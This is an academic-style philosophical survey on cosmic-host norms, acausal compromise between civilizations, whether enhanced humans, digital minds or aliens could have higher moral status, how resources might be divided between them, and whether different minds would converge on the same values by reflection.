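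He suggests that the host may want us to build superintelligence, because such a mind could work out the norms and act on them better than we can. The host might therefore dislike delays that raise the risk of our never building one. It might also want us to succeed in giving a superintelligence human values, because human wants are fairly easy to satisfy. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred.

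### Where the chain could break

The case for deferring to a host requires at least five things:

1. Distant civilizations reason in ways that we would recognise as rational.
2. They can coordinate across enormous distances.
3. They have stable preferences about places they do not control.
4. Those preferences give us reasons to act.
5. We, or a superintelligence we build, can find out what the preferences are.

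Each assumption relies on the ones before it. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true would be about 17 per cent.

The fourth assumption depends on the difference between a norm and domination. A norm lasts because several parties expect one another to keep it. If one party can impose a rule with almost no effort, the rule is just an order. Bostrom defines the host as the entity or entities whose preferences dominate, and a single tyrant could fit that description. We might be wise to obey a tyrant, but the derivative ground would lose most of its force. Bostrom says that immigrants may have moral reason to obey their new country's laws, but a conquered people would not have the same reason to obey an invader.

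Many civilizations may not want influence over distant places. In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), the novelist Stanisław Lem imagined advanced societies that withdraw into their own artificial surroundings. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum argued in 2009 that resource limits may prevent civilizations from expanding exponentially. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggested that some might lie dormant until the universe cools and computing becomes more efficient. Armstrong and Sandberg also gave a reason to expect expansion anyway, since a small splinter group could start it even if most of its society objected. If they are right, the most influential civilizations could be the most acquisitive. It would still be prudent to respect them, but we would have little reason to think them wiser than civilizations that do not expand.

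The fifth assumption is also doubtful. Bostrom admits that without a message from the host, we may be able to learn its moral views only through our own moral thinking. Reasoning alone may not even reveal whether a host exists. He suggests keeping our options open until we know more, but warns that the norms might already apply to what we do.

In *Base Camp*, Bostrom guesses that the norms require us to avoid harming things the host probably cares about, support cooperation, contribute resources and be modest. He thinks one good reason to rescue a bumblebee that strays into your house is "to play C with the great unknown", where C stands for "cooperate". Many people would accept this advice without believing in a host, so it is fairly safe to follow. But it gives little help with hard cases, such as whether to stop the child-eating aliens by force.

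Early tests of language models are weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do. When given written principles that assumed a 90 per cent chance of a cosmic host, Gemini 3 Pro shifted towards host-friendly answers more than the other models did. GPT-5.1's answers mostly favoured reducing suffering, and Claude Opus 4.5's favoured human welfare. The test used only 30 moral scenarios. Language models wrote these from stories that were probably in their training data, so the answers may reflect patterns learned in training.

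### A shared morality or a shared policy

Wei Dai, in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, separates what one should value from how one should cooperate and compromise. If most intelligent beings merged their preferences through a "grand acausal bargain", a deal among parties that cannot affect one another, he would not count this as discovering the same values. By this standard, Oesterheld's compromise is a shared policy but not necessarily a shared set of values, since two civilizations could maximize the same function while one cared only about art and the other only about suffering.

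We can test whether a civilization shares a value by asking what it would do if cooperation no longer benefited it. In an example from Oesterheld, two agents will each get a share of control over a machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake, but they do not yet know which. One values a strawberry cake at 2 units and a vanilla cake at 1, and the other values them the opposite way. Each can keep one cake or send 1.2 cakes to the other.

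If the two flavours are equally likely and both agents are selfish, each expects 1.5 units. If both send cake wherever it produces more value, the agent who prefers the machine's flavour gets 2.2 cakes, worth 4.4 units, and the other gets nothing. Each then expects 2.2 units, so both have reason to agree to this in advance.

The machine turns out to make vanilla. The strawberry lover now gets nothing by keeping to the compromise and 1 unit if both act selfishly. Oesterheld thinks he should keep to it, because he would have committed to it before he knew the flavour. His reason is still what he wanted for himself at the start, and he need not care whether the other agent enjoys the cake. Someone who valued both agents' enjoyment equally would send the cake without an earlier commitment.

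The difference matters more when the other side's aims are terrible. If enough distant civilizations valued eating their children, and opponents of the practice did not outweigh them, the compromise might give humans a reason to tolerate or even promote it. A human who complied could still think the practice was evil and would stop helping if the correlation disappeared, so it would be misleading to say that she and the child-eaters shared a morality.

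Someone who accepts Bostrom's constitutive ground could object that a norm that civilizations throughout the universe keep and enforce *is* part of morality. Even then, those civilizations would share a standard of conduct without having to care about the same things. Oesterheld's compromise is still a common goal system, but only for minds that care about distant places, accept this kind of evidential reasoning and think in similar enough ways.

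A policy could also become a shared value over time. Bostrom argues that when something reliably brings rewards, people may come to value it for its own sake. A civilization that protected art for a thousand generations to satisfy the compromise might eventually love the art, and would then keep protecting it even if its philosophers rejected superrationality.

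## Whether more capable minds count for more

Oesterheld's compromise needs a weight for each civilization's values. Someone might propose larger weights for civilizations with more capable minds, for either of two reasons. Such minds might have higher moral status, so that their interests or rights count for more than a human's even when the same amount is at stake. Or they might have the same status as humans but more welfare to gain or lose.

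A being can have more at stake without having higher status, as with the extraterrestrial who has ten thousand years left to live. If a drug could give forty equally good years to either an unaugmented or an augmented human, only a difference in status would be a reason to give it to the augmented one.

### A threshold with nothing above it

The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that more capable minds do not have higher moral status. He starts from the Kantian idea that persons have their status because they can act on reasons and hold one another to account. Some people do this better than others, but few would say that they therefore have a stronger right to life. Buchanan concludes that personhood is a threshold above which everyone has the same status, so making a person cleverer does not raise that person's status. He adds that nobody has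 described what a higher threshold would require, although he grants that this does not show the idea of one to be incoherent.

On a scalar view, by contrast, status rises with each increase in capacity. This view allows for higher statuses, but it also ranks clever humans above less clever ones. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, says he knows of nobody who thinks that protection against being sacrificed rises in this way. The main dispute is therefore whether there could be a second threshold above personhood.

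In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Agar borrows a distinction between strong and weak thresholds for moral status. Above a *strong* threshold, no improvement changes a being's status. Above a *weak* one, moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. Agar compares weak thresholds to a language school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Students in the intermediate class vary a good deal, but one who improves enough will move up. All present humans could belong to one such class, so their equal status does not show that the threshold is strong. However, a moral threshold needs a reason for being where it is, whereas a school can draw its lines wherever is convenient for teaching.

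### Reliable and haphazard moral agents

David DeGrazia replies to Buchanan that anyone who ranks persons above animals because of their capacities may have to accept a still higher rank for more capable beings. He imagines genetically changed people in the year 2145 who typically learn ten to twelve languages and reason far better than we do. They are impartial whenever morality requires it, judge as well under stress as at leisure, and regard weakness of will as a psychological disorder. We are haphazard moral agents compared with them, and DeGrazia thinks they would have about as much justification for ranking themselves above us as we have for ranking ourselves above animals.

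A defender of Buchanan can say that humans, unlike animals, are at least accountable for what they do. DeGrazia answers that a well-trained dog is slightly accountable, since its owner can expect it to come when called and not to bite family friends. Buchanan denies this, and says DeGrazia's superior beings would be more admirable than us without having higher status.

Buchanan seems right that a dog may learn not to bite but cannot ask whether the rule against biting is fair. Humans can ask this about any rule, including one that superior beings impose on them. If status depends on being able to ask for reasons and give them, someone who does this with fewer mistakes is more skilled but does not have higher status.

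This answer does not rule out that a new kind of ability could raise moral status. McMahan suspects, like Buchanan, that more of the same capacities would not raise status, but suggests that enhancing many capacities together might produce new ones. Gray (2020) reports in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* that Stan Husi finds strong thresholds implausible for another reason. A being could lose a great deal of status by losing a little rationality and falling below the threshold, while gaining any amount would not raise its status. But voting rights work the same way, since a person just below the voting age has no vote and a forty-year-old has no more votes than a twenty-year-old. The asymmetry is acceptable if there is a good reason to treat everyone above the line equally, and mutual accountability might be one.

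McMahan also suggests what higher status would involve. Most people think it can be permissible to kill an innocent person if that is the only way to save enough other innocent people from being killed. Suppose "enough" means about a thousand. McMahan imagines "supra-persons", whose mental capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. He finds it plausible that one could kill a human to save only 900 supra-persons, but could kill a supra-person only to save at least 1,100 humans, or perhaps 2,000.

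These numbers do not isolate the effect of status, because McMahan also supposes that supra-persons live much longer and are capable of much greater well-being. Each of them would lose more by dying, which could explain the difference even if everyone had the same status. A better test would use supra-persons who each had only as much good life left as an ordinary human.

Terrill (2021) goes further in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, arguing that respect-based views like Buchanan's don't just allow a higher threshold but imply one if post-persons exist. If full status is the highest there is, post-persons would have it and ordinary humans would have only partial status, as animals do now. Terrill compares treating post-persons as our equals to treating a brilliant mathematician as if she did not know basic arithmetic.

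Terrill defines post-persons as radically enhanced beings with higher status than ours, so anyone who admits that they exist has already admitted that they outrank us. His reply to this objection is that his claim is about what respect-based views value in principle. But Buchanan can accept that radically enhanced beings could exist and deny that any of them would be post-persons. The comparison with the mathematician does not rule this out, because we can recognise her ability without giving her a stronger right to life.

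### Statuses that humans could not describe

Agar agrees that nobody can say what would make a being a post-person, but he thinks we should expect this. If higher status depended on some advanced form of reasoning, anyone who really understood that reasoning could do it, at least haltingly, and would already have the status. In the same way, someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a famous result about the limits of mathematical proof, can work through its key steps. Agar therefore argues for higher statuses indirectly:

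1. We know of three levels of status. Rocks have none, sentient animals such as sheep have some, and persons have more.
2. Practical reasoning, like mathematics, has no upper limit, so there is a vast range of possible minds above ours.
3. Since three levels fall within the small range of minds that we know, there are probably more in the rest.
4. Much cleverer beings would probably recognise a higher level, and we should defer to them. Agar similarly accepts from mathematicians that 0.999… equals 1, although it still seems absurd to him.

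He compares this with the argument that there is probably intelligent life elsewhere because it evolved on Earth. That argument generalizes from one planet, while he generalizes from three levels of status.

Michael Hauskeller rejects Agar's inference. He thinks talk of moral status is mostly shorthand for differences in capacity that seem morally relevant. A rock has no status because nothing we do to it can hurt it. A sheep can suffer, and a person can also suffer injustices that a sheep cannot, such as a broken promise. On this account, we cannot infer a higher status from the existence of lower ones. Agar would need to show that post-persons could be wronged in some further way, and their greater intelligence alone is not enough to establish this.

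Agar's appeal to deference is also doubtful. Mathematicians gain nothing if he believes them that 0.999… equals 1, and he can follow some of their proofs. Post-persons would be claiming superiority for themselves on grounds that no human could check. Hume noticed how easily Europeans persuaded themselves that justice did not protect American Indians. If Agar is right that we could not understand the grounds for higher status, we could not distinguish a true claim to it from a sincere mistake like the Europeans'.

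### Whether it would be wrong to create post-persons

Agar concludes that we should not risk creating post-persons. He assumes that they would behave perfectly and treat humans exactly as humans deserved, but he worries that humans would deserve less than they do now.

He bases this on a distinction between emergencies and opportunities. In a *supreme emergency*, it may be right to sacrifice a few people to save many more, as when some workers at a nuclear plant must die to save a town. A *supreme opportunity* is a chance to gain a great benefit by sacrificing someone. We don't let researchers kill unwilling people even for a medical breakthrough, but we let them kill monkeys.

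Agar considers two explanations for the protection people have. It may come from their ability to reason, in which case they would keep it after post-persons arrived, or from having the highest status of anyone involved, in which case they would lose it. He prefers the second explanation because every gap in status that we know of seems to permit higher beings to use lower ones. For example, people feed carrots to rabbits and infect monkeys to study human diseases. He also doesn't expect humans to receive much in return. Monkeys have suffered in research on Parkinson's disease, but nobody would treat a monkey before a human patient. Since we have no duty to create post-persons, Agar thinks we should avoid creating beings whose needs would take priority over ours.

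The examples of carrots and monkeys are weak evidence for this. Singer and many others deny that we may use animals as we do, and a practice can be common without being justified. A monkey also differs from a human in more than rank, because it cannot understand an experiment or refuse to take part. Humans would keep that ability however intelligent other beings became, which favours the explanation Agar rejects.

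The two halves of Agar's argument are also in tension. He wants us to defer to cleverer beings about moral status, but they might also conclude that creating them was right. He would then have to explain why we should trust them about moral status but not about whether we should have created them.

In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Thomas Douglas (2012) accepts that post-persons are possible but doubts that creating them would be wrong. He describes the harm that Agar fears as a "meta-harm", because nobody has yet injured the humans but it has become permissible to harm them in more situations. As his title indicates, Douglas thinks other benefits could make up for this. Suppose post-persons cured most diseases and rarely had reason to sacrifice anyone. Humans would have less protection in principle but would live longer and more safely. Whether they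 would be better off overall depends on how much they mind being eligible for sacrifice, even if it never happens.

Terrill suggests another way to reduce the danger. If humans may one day have only partial moral status, they have a selfish reason to strengthen its protections now, which would also benefit animals. But post-persons would have little reason to follow our precedent if they knew we had set it out of self-interest.

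Gray reverses the ranking. He expects radically enhanced people to control their mental states, perhaps with implants that use light to stimulate particular brain cells. They could dampen pain, or enjoy the mental benefits of a long walk while sitting on the couch. This would make them less vulnerable than us, and because Gray bases moral status on vulnerability, he concludes that they would rank below us. This seems to confuse how much help someone needs with how much she matters. Murdering a healthy woman with good locks on her doors would be just as wrong as murdering her frail neighbour, even though the neighbour needs more protection.

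### Aliens who behave better than we do

Agar's advice not to create post-persons would be no use if they had already evolved elsewhere. Some defenders of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence hope that they have. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is good to seek moral education.
2. Morally superior beings could give us some.
3. At least some of the morally superior beings that can exist are extraterrestrial.
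4. The search is our way of communicating with them.
5. It is therefore morally admirable to support the search.

They define morally superior beings as those that reason well about morality and always act on their conclusions. To support the third step, they point out that most Earth-like planets are much older than Earth, and that their median age is about 2 billion years greater. Any technological civilization can destroy itself, so those that survive have probably learned to control their aggression. If moral improvement is the best way to do this, the oldest civilizations are likely to be the best behaved.

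Survival is weaker evidence of goodness than this suggests, because the pressure to survive favours civilizations that do not destroy themselves, whatever they do to outsiders. Throgs could keep the peace at home and flay everyone else, and a dictatorship might prevent nuclear war by terrifying its subjects.

These writers also treat excellent moral conduct as sufficient for superior moral status. That confuses being a better moral agent with counting for more as a moral patient. If a fire trapped a saint and a petty thief, a rescuer might save the saint because other people depend on her, but few would say that the thief's life mattered less for his own sake. Kant describes a holy will, which always does what reason requires, but his Formula of Humanity gives it no more protection than it gives us. We would have good reason to listen to morally better aliens, but their goodness would not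 entitle them to use us. Terrill adds that very generous post-persons might choose to save humans before themselves.

### Aliens that do not notice human minds

An alien could also treat humans as lower beings without having any view about their rank. *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans* (Szocik and Abylkasymova, 2022) challenges the common assumption that a greater intelligence must include ours as an earlier stage and so understand it. An alien intelligence that evolved for other purposes might see no sign of a mind in our mathematics, art or radio signals. It might study a human brain much as we study the brain of a fish.

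Szocik and Abylkasymova think humans could be safer if aliens did not recognize them as intelligent. Some theorists fear that civilizations will attack any other intelligent species before it can attack them. Aliens that took us for simple organisms would have less reason to attack first. They might even protect us, as space agencies try not to contaminate places that may hold traces of life. But they might also crush people while landing, paying them no more attention than we pay to insects on a road, or destroy all life on Earth in case it later became intelligent. Because of such risks, Szocik and Abylkasymova recommend doing everything possible to avoid detection by aliens of this kind.

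The mistake would matter most if the aliens based moral status on intelligence alone. If they also cared about suffering, and could detect it in us, they would have reason to land more carefully. Buchanan would say that humans keep their full status, since being overlooked does not make anyone less accountable. We could not tell the aliens this, because in this scenario they would not recognise anything we did as communication.

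### Equal status and unequal welfare

DeGrazia tentatively prefers to drop levels of moral status and hold that all sentient beings count morally, with differences in treatment depending on their interests. He discusses a sinking lifeboat carrying four people and a dog, in which everyone will drown unless one goes overboard. Even defenders of animals choose to sacrifice the dog, and DeGrazia explains that this is because the dog would lose much less than a person would.

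This approach seems to protect humans, because nobody could outrank them. But if the other passengers were augmented humans with thousands of good years ahead of them, an ordinary human would take the dog's place. *The perils of post persons* notes that interest-based theories draw a less clear line between persons and animals, which makes it more plausible that post-persons could justifiably treat us as we treat animals. Utilitarians have partly restored the line by pointing to desires that most animals lack, such as the desire to go on living, but post-persons might have further desires that we lack.

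Robert Nozick imagined a *utility monster* in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a being that gains far more welfare from any sacrifice than its victims lose. If we must maximize total welfare, it seems we should all sacrifice ourselves to the monster. Nozick thought this absurd and used it as an objection to utilitarianism. Derek Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that for the objection to work, the monster's life would have to be millions of times better than ours, and that we cannot really imagine such a life. We should therefore put less trust in our reaction to the case.

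Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom make the utility monster easier to imagine in "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021) by discussing *super-beneficiaries*, which are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Digital minds could be super-beneficiaries because they might need very little to live on, reproduce quickly, feel stronger pleasures or run much faster than human brains. A brain emulation that ran a thousand times as fast as a person would have 80,000 years of experience in an 80-year lifetime. None of these differences has to be unimaginably large, because moderate differences can multiply. A mind that ran a hundred times as fast, felt ten times as much and needed a tenth of the resources would produce ten thousand times as much welfare from the same resources.

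Shulman and Bostrom distinguish such minds from "super-patients", which would have higher moral status. A being could be one or both.

### Dividing 100 units

Suppose a human and an augmented human share 100 units of resources. The human's welfare is √*x* if she gets *x* units, and the augmented human's is 10√*y* if he gets *y* units. Each extra unit benefits either of them less than the one before, but he gets ten times as much welfare from any given amount as she would.

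Total welfare is largest when a little more resources would do equal good for either of them. A small addition raises her welfare at a rate of 1/(2√*x*) and his at a rate of 10/(2√*y*). These rates are equal when √*y* = 10√*x*, so *y* = 100*x*. Since they share 100 units, *x* = 100/101, and the human gets about 1 unit.

Another rule is to maximize the sum of the logarithms of their welfare. The logarithm of 10√*y* is log 10 + ½ log *y*, so his advantage becomes a constant that doesn't depend on how we divide the resources. That leaves ½ log *x* + ½ log *y*, which is largest when they get 50 each. This rule also maximizes the product of their welfare, so it agrees with Nash's bargaining solution if both would get nothing without a deal.

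A rule that made them equally well off would instead give the human nearly everything, because she needs 100 times as much as he does to reach the same level.

| Rule | Human's units | Augmented human's units | Human's welfare | Augmented human's welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total welfare | 0.99 | 99.01 | 1.00 | 99.50 | 100.50 |
| Largest sum of logarithms | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 70.71 | 77.78 |
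| Equal welfare | 99.01 | 0.99 | 9.95 | 9.95 | 19.90 |

The human's losses under the largest total are easier to reduce than they appear from the table. If she got 10 units, her welfare would more than triple to 3.16, and the total would fall only to 98.03, about 2.5 per cent below its maximum. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar point about a future that digital minds have made enormously rich. If humans kept 0.01 per cent of the resources and super-beneficiaries got the rest, a utilitarian would have nearly everything she wanted, and humans could still be far richer than they are now. People who are unsure which rule is right therefore have a good reason to compromise.

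The numbers also depend on how much the augmented human gains from extra resources, which is different from how happy he is. Gray's enhanced people might be happy on very little. Suppose the augmented human's welfare is 90 + ½√*y*. He is then extremely well off even with nothing, but gains only half as much as the human from a given amount. Total welfare is now highest when she gets 80 units and he gets 20. He would still lose more by dying, so a utilitarian might save his life before hers but give her most of the resources.

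The logarithmic rule protects the human only while there are few augmented humans. If 99 of them shared the 100 units with her, the rule would give everyone 1 unit, and she would do no better than when the aim was the largest total and there was only one augmented human. Minds that could easily copy themselves could increase their combined share this way. The rule also cannot rank outcomes in which someone's life is worse than nothing, because negative numbers have no ordinary logarithm.

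If the augmented human had higher status and counted for twice as much, the logarithmic rule would give him about 67 units and the human 33. The rule that maximizes total welfare would reduce her share from about 1 unit to a quarter of a unit. Under the logarithmic rule, the division depends on his status but not on his tenfold capacity for welfare, so people who accept that rule need to settle whether post-persons would have higher status.

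### The price in beliefs about equality

Buchanan can keep the belief that all persons are equal only by giving up the idea that status keeps rising with mental capacity. He also needs to explain why infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities, if they cannot give reasons, have the same protection as other humans. If being human is what protects them, status does not depend on capacity alone, which also weakens the argument for ranking post-persons above us.

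Agar can hold that all present persons have equal status, but he must give up the belief that a person's rights depend only on what she is like. On his preferred explanation, she could lose her protection from being experimented on because someone cleverer was born elsewhere. DeGrazia avoids this by rejecting the common belief that persons have higher status than animals.

The dispute about welfare also affects how humans treat one another. Amartya Sen argued in "Equality of What?" (1980) that maximizing total welfare would give less income to a disabled person who got half as much welfare from each unit as others did. Anyone who favors maximizing total welfare must accept this result or explain why humans are different. The logarithmic rule avoids it, but only because it does not always count equal gains in welfare equally. When the human and the augmented human have 50 units each, a small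 gain in the human's welfare counts ten times as much as an equal gain in the augmented human's.

To conclude that a superior mind had a higher moral status than ours, we would need to learn of a capacity that made it vulnerable to a new kind of wrong. We would also need a reason to think that beings without this capacity deserved less protection than before. Agar thinks we could never fully understand such a capacity. If so, humans might never have good enough grounds to accept a lower status, even if that ranking were correct.

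Scientists could settle more of the question about welfare, such as whether augmented humans feel more and how much they gain from extra resources. They would still need a common scale for comparing feelings in different kinds of mind. Even with a perfect scale, we would have to decide whether a gain matters less when it goes to someone who is already much better off. Many people would refuse to give the augmented human 99 units to improve an already delightful life. More would agree if he needed those units to end an agony ten times worse than any ordinary human could feel. This suggests that people care about how badly off someone is as well as how much he would gain. Neither maximizing total welfare nor dividing resources equally fully accounts for both concerns.

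## Whether different minds would reach the same values by reflection

If all minds ended up with the same values, nobody would have to decide whose should get more weight. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin gave a reason to doubt that they would. He thought any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as ours, but he did not expect every conscience to approve of the same things. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters.

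Sidgwick replied in 1872 that a superior bee would aspire to "a milder solution of the population question", because its intelligence would improve on its instincts. Darwin was not convinced, since many human societies had limited their numbers by killing infant girls despite their intelligence.

Michael Ruse, a philosopher of biology, applied Darwin's idea to extraterrestrials in "Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?" (1985). He treats morality as an adaptation that helps social animals cooperate, so intelligent aliens might have a moral sense too. Its rules would depend on their biology, and a human rule about sex need not hold among beings that reproduce differently. A year later, Ruse and the biologist Edward O. Wilson wrote that an alien species could easily evolve rules that its members thought highly moral and humans found repugnant, such as rules favouring cannibalism or killing one's parents.

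Beings can follow different rules while sharing the same basic values. Among humans, rape is wrong largely because the victim does not consent and suffers. If no Andromedan minded the same physical act, it would not wrong anyone in that way, and humans could accept this without changing their principles. Darwin's example is harder to explain this way, because the brothers who are killed presumably want to live.

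### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) uses evolution to argue against moral realism. Her premise is that natural selection has enormously influenced what humans value. People in nearly all cultures think they have reason to survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures with the opposite values would have walked off cliffs and attacked their young, and would soon have died out.

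Natural selection influenced human values indirectly, by shaping simple tendencies that our ancestors had before they could speak, such as an urge to feed their offspring. These tendencies later shaped people's considered judgments. If humans had evolved like lions, women might hold nothing against a man who killed their children. If we had evolved like social insects, we might value our own survival only when it was useful to the community.

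A realist has to explain how these evolutionary pressures relate to moral truths that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Street thinks both possible answers fail.

The realist may say that selection shaped our values in ways unrelated to the truth. In that case, our values could be mostly true only by an extraordinary coincidence. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The realist might reply that reflection can correct our course, as a compass would. Street answers that selection has also influenced the values we reflect with.

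Alternatively, the realist may say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Parfit suggested that humans may have been selected for responding to reasons, as cheetahs were for speed. Street calls this the *tracking account* and evaluates it as a scientific hypothesis. According to the rival *adaptive link account*, the belief that we should return favours spread because it made our ancestors return them, whether or not it was true. The belief worked like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Street thinks this account, which does not assume independent moral truths, is simpler and clearer, and better explains why people hold these particular values.

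If natural selection tracks moral truth, species on different planets should tend towards the same values, much as they would tend towards the same beliefs about falling rocks. If selection only produces useful links between situations and responses, as the adaptive link account holds, their values should vary with what was useful to their ancestors. Some agreement would still be possible, because returning favours may be useful on many planets.

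### Whether reason leads to impartiality

de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, defend realism by giving up many common moral beliefs. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution explains why people favour themselves and their families, so the fact that this seems right to us is poor evidence that it is right.
2. Evolution does not explain the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as our own, because acting on it would usually leave us with fewer descendants.
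3. Evolution did favour a general ability to reason, and the ability to grasp moral truths could be a by-product of it.
4. Impartial benevolence therefore survives Street's argument, and egoism does not.

Sidgwick could not choose between egoism and benevolence because both seemed rational to him. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right, evolution settles the question in favour of benevolence and gives us reason to expect that a superior bee could work out that her brothers' lives matter.

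Guy Kahane objects in *Evolution and impartiality* that benevolence is no use without some idea of what is good for people. Selection can easily explain why we think suffering is bad, so if evolutionary explanations discredit partiality, they discredit this belief too. He argues that if we can defend the belief in some other way, the case against partiality fails. A hedonist could defend the belief by introspection, as Sinhababu and Rawlette do, but egoists dispute what introspection shows.

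Other critics disagree about how benevolence and egoism compare. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that benevolence is open to debunking too. Roger Crisp used to accept that benevolence survives debunking but thought egoism was equally strong. More recently, Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, says that utilitarian reasons are stable but egoism is vulnerable once we examine evolution and assumptions about personal identity.

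A further problem is that the same test would lead intelligent bees to accept something close to egoism, which it would lead humans to reject. Selection has made worker bees devoted to their colony and fairly careless of their own lives. A bee philosopher who applied the test would distrust her devotion to the colony, because evolution explains it. She would have no such explanation for a belief that her own survival mattered for its own sake, so she would keep it.

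De Lazari-Radek and Singer could answer that devotion to one colony is not universal benevolence. Evolution would not explain a bee's concern for rival colonies any better than it explains our concern for distant strangers, so both species could keep the principle of impartial benevolence. This is a good answer, but the bee could also keep the principle of self-interest. If the two species then compared their conclusions, they would be left with the two principles that Sidgwick could not choose between.

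### Possible minds and evolved minds

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is often cited against the idea that different minds would converge on the same values. "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) argues that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake.

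The thesis rules out the idea that skill at planning is enough to make every possible mind good. It is compatible with moral realism, because a very intelligent agent might know what is right and not care, or might plan brilliantly but lack whatever ability it takes to form moral beliefs.

Because the thesis covers only what is possible in principle, we can't use it to predict which goals aliens are likely to have. Suppose there are a thousand possible final goals, each compatible with great intelligence. The thesis would be true whether 99 per cent of the civilizations that ever exist had the same goal or every goal were equally common. To predict aliens' goals, we would need to know how alien minds come to exist.

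Evolved minds come from parents that survived and reproduced, and those that build spaceships have probably cooperated in large groups, so some goals are much more likely than others. A species that wanted only to starve would die out. An engineer who can choose any goal for an artificial mind is less constrained than natural selection, so the thesis is a better guide to what someone could build than to what has evolved.

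### Six possibilities

Whether reflection would lead evolved minds to the same values depends partly on what reflection can discover. Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* lists six views he finds plausible, though he is uncertain which is right. The last column below adds what each view suggests about aliens.

| Alternative | Dai's label | What to expect of aliens |
|---|---|---|
| There are facts about what everyone should prefer, and advanced species tend to discover and follow them | Realist and internalist | Most advanced civilizations have similar values, with a few exceptions such as paperclip maximizers |
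| There are such facts, but they motivate only part of each mind | Realist and externalist | Civilizations share moral values but also have peculiar aims of their own |
| No facts settle what to value, but there is a correct way to turn emotions and drives into consistent preferences | Relativist | Species with similar drives reach similar values, and other species do not |
| There is no correct way, but each individual's reflection leads to one stable result | Subjectivist | Each alien has real values of its own, which depend on its psychology |
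| Reflection can lead the same individual to different results | Moral anti-realist | Even one alien's final values may be impossible to predict |
| There are no facts about what is rational either | Normative anti-realist | Aliens may differ from us about how to make decisions as well as what to value |

Dai thinks small accidents might matter on the fifth view, such as whether someone drank coffee before starting to reflect or which philosophical argument she heard first. If so, even one person's extrapolated volition would have no single answer. The sixth view would also be a problem for Oesterheld's compromise between distant civilizations, which depends on their reasoning about decisions in similar ways.

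The table also shows why agreement would not prove realism. If humans and an alien species both valued friendship after long reflection, the first view could explain it, but so could the third or fourth if the two species had similar social instincts. Agreement among many species with very different instincts would be better evidence for one of the first two views.

### A 75 per cent guess

One can argue for convergence without assuming that there are independent moral truths. The *convergent morality thesis* holds that more than a tiny fraction of possible minds have extrapolated volitions that roughly coincide with each other and with what we would end up thinking was good. A defender of the thesis gives it a probability of about 75 per cent, up from 60 per cent two years earlier, but says the estimate is not robust.

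The main evidence that different minds would reach the same values by reflection comes from how people regard moral reflection. People often reach conclusions by arguments that would have persuaded their earlier selves. They are more likely to move towards the views of wise people who have thought hard about a subject than the reverse. If we had to give someone control of the universe, we might care more about whether they would seriously try to find out what is right than about their present opinions. These attitudes make less sense for matters of taste, such as a favourite colour, so reflection seems to move people's moral views in some common direction.

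Aliens could share part of our morality for practical reasons. Suppose one society cares most about making paperclips and another about making staples. Both might forbid theft, because a society without theft can produce more of what it values. They would still disagree about which goal matters most.

Human morality may also have begun as a means to an end, since it helped people raise children and win conflicts. The defender of the thesis thinks reflection has already taken us beyond that end, and considers three places it might lead:

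| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Each human would end up with significantly different values | 40% |
| Many humans would converge, but we could not expect aliens to join them | 15% |
| Human values would converge on something more universal, which some aliens would also reach | 45% |

The second outcome gets the lowest probability because it requires humans to be unusually close to one another compared with other minds. But we should expect this closeness, because all humans have recent common ancestors, nearly identical genes and the same basic emotions, and share none of these with an alien. The second outcome therefore deserves more than 15 per cent, and much of the increase should probably come from the third.

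The 45 per cent is also well below the 75 per cent for the whole thesis. The difference may come from a second route to agreement, through bargains between civilizations that never meet. One critic objects, as Dai would, that people bargain when they have not converged. The defender replies that bargaining and convergence may not be fully separate, because a civilization that learns of a cosmic agreement might take it into account as it reflects.

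Other critics accept that human views overlap but doubt that they overlap enough, and suggest that conformity could explain much of the overlap. If so, we should not expect to agree with societies that have never influenced ours.

The defender also suggests giving less weight in our decisions to the possibility that each human's values would diverge on reflection. If they did, our own future selves might want something we do not want now, so we would have less reason to care whose values won. A critic answers that our reflective values would probably still resemble our present ones more than a stranger's would. Even people who never agreed could each get much of what they wanted by trading.

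### Agreement that is accurate and motivates

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask whether most people with power would come to hold the same moral view, whether it would be the right one, and whether they would act on it. They call an outcome that meets all three conditions widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, and they think it unlikely even under favourable conditions.

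Present agreement about what is good is weak evidence that different minds would reach the same values by reflection. People with different ultimate values still agree about health and wealth, because these help with almost any goal. For example, a hedonist and someone who thinks welfare consists of satisfied preferences can both support a hospital. But with enough technology, the hedonist might prefer a life of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left to satisfy, which the other would think a poor life.

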